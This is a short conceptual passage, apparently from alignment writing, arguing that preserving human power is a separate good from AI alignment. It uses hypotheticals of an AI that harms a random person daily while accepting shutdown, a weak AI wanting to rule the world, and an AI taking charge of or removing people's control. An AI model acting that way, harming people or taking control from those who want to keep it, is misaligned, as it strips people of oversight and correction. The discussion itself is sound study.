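People can keep their power around an AI that is not aligned with them. Turner imagines an AI that hurts one randomly chosen person a day but never stops anybody from switching it off. People can correct this AI, but it is not trying to do what they want. A weak AI that wants to rule the world may also leave people's power intact because it cannot take it away.

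An aligned AI may also reduce its principal's power if the principal asks it to. A man who is trying to stop drinking may want his assistant to refuse to order whisky, even if he pleads later. According to Luck, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that we want to be the family pet and have somebody look after us. An AI aligned with people who really wanted this would take charge of them, whereas one that maximized their power might refuse, because it would give weight to goals they did not have.

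Measures of human power therefore describe a separate good from alignment. They still help us judge alignment, because most people want to keep control of their own lives, and an AI trying to do what they wanted would take this into account. If an AI takes power from people who wanted to keep it, this is evidence that it is misaligned with them, even if it gives them everything else they ask for.

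The kind ruler can also be fully aligned with the traders while she dominates them, if they are content to live under somebody they cannot remove. But if they want to be able to vote her out and she refuses to let them, she is not trying to do everything they want, even if she looks after the markets well.
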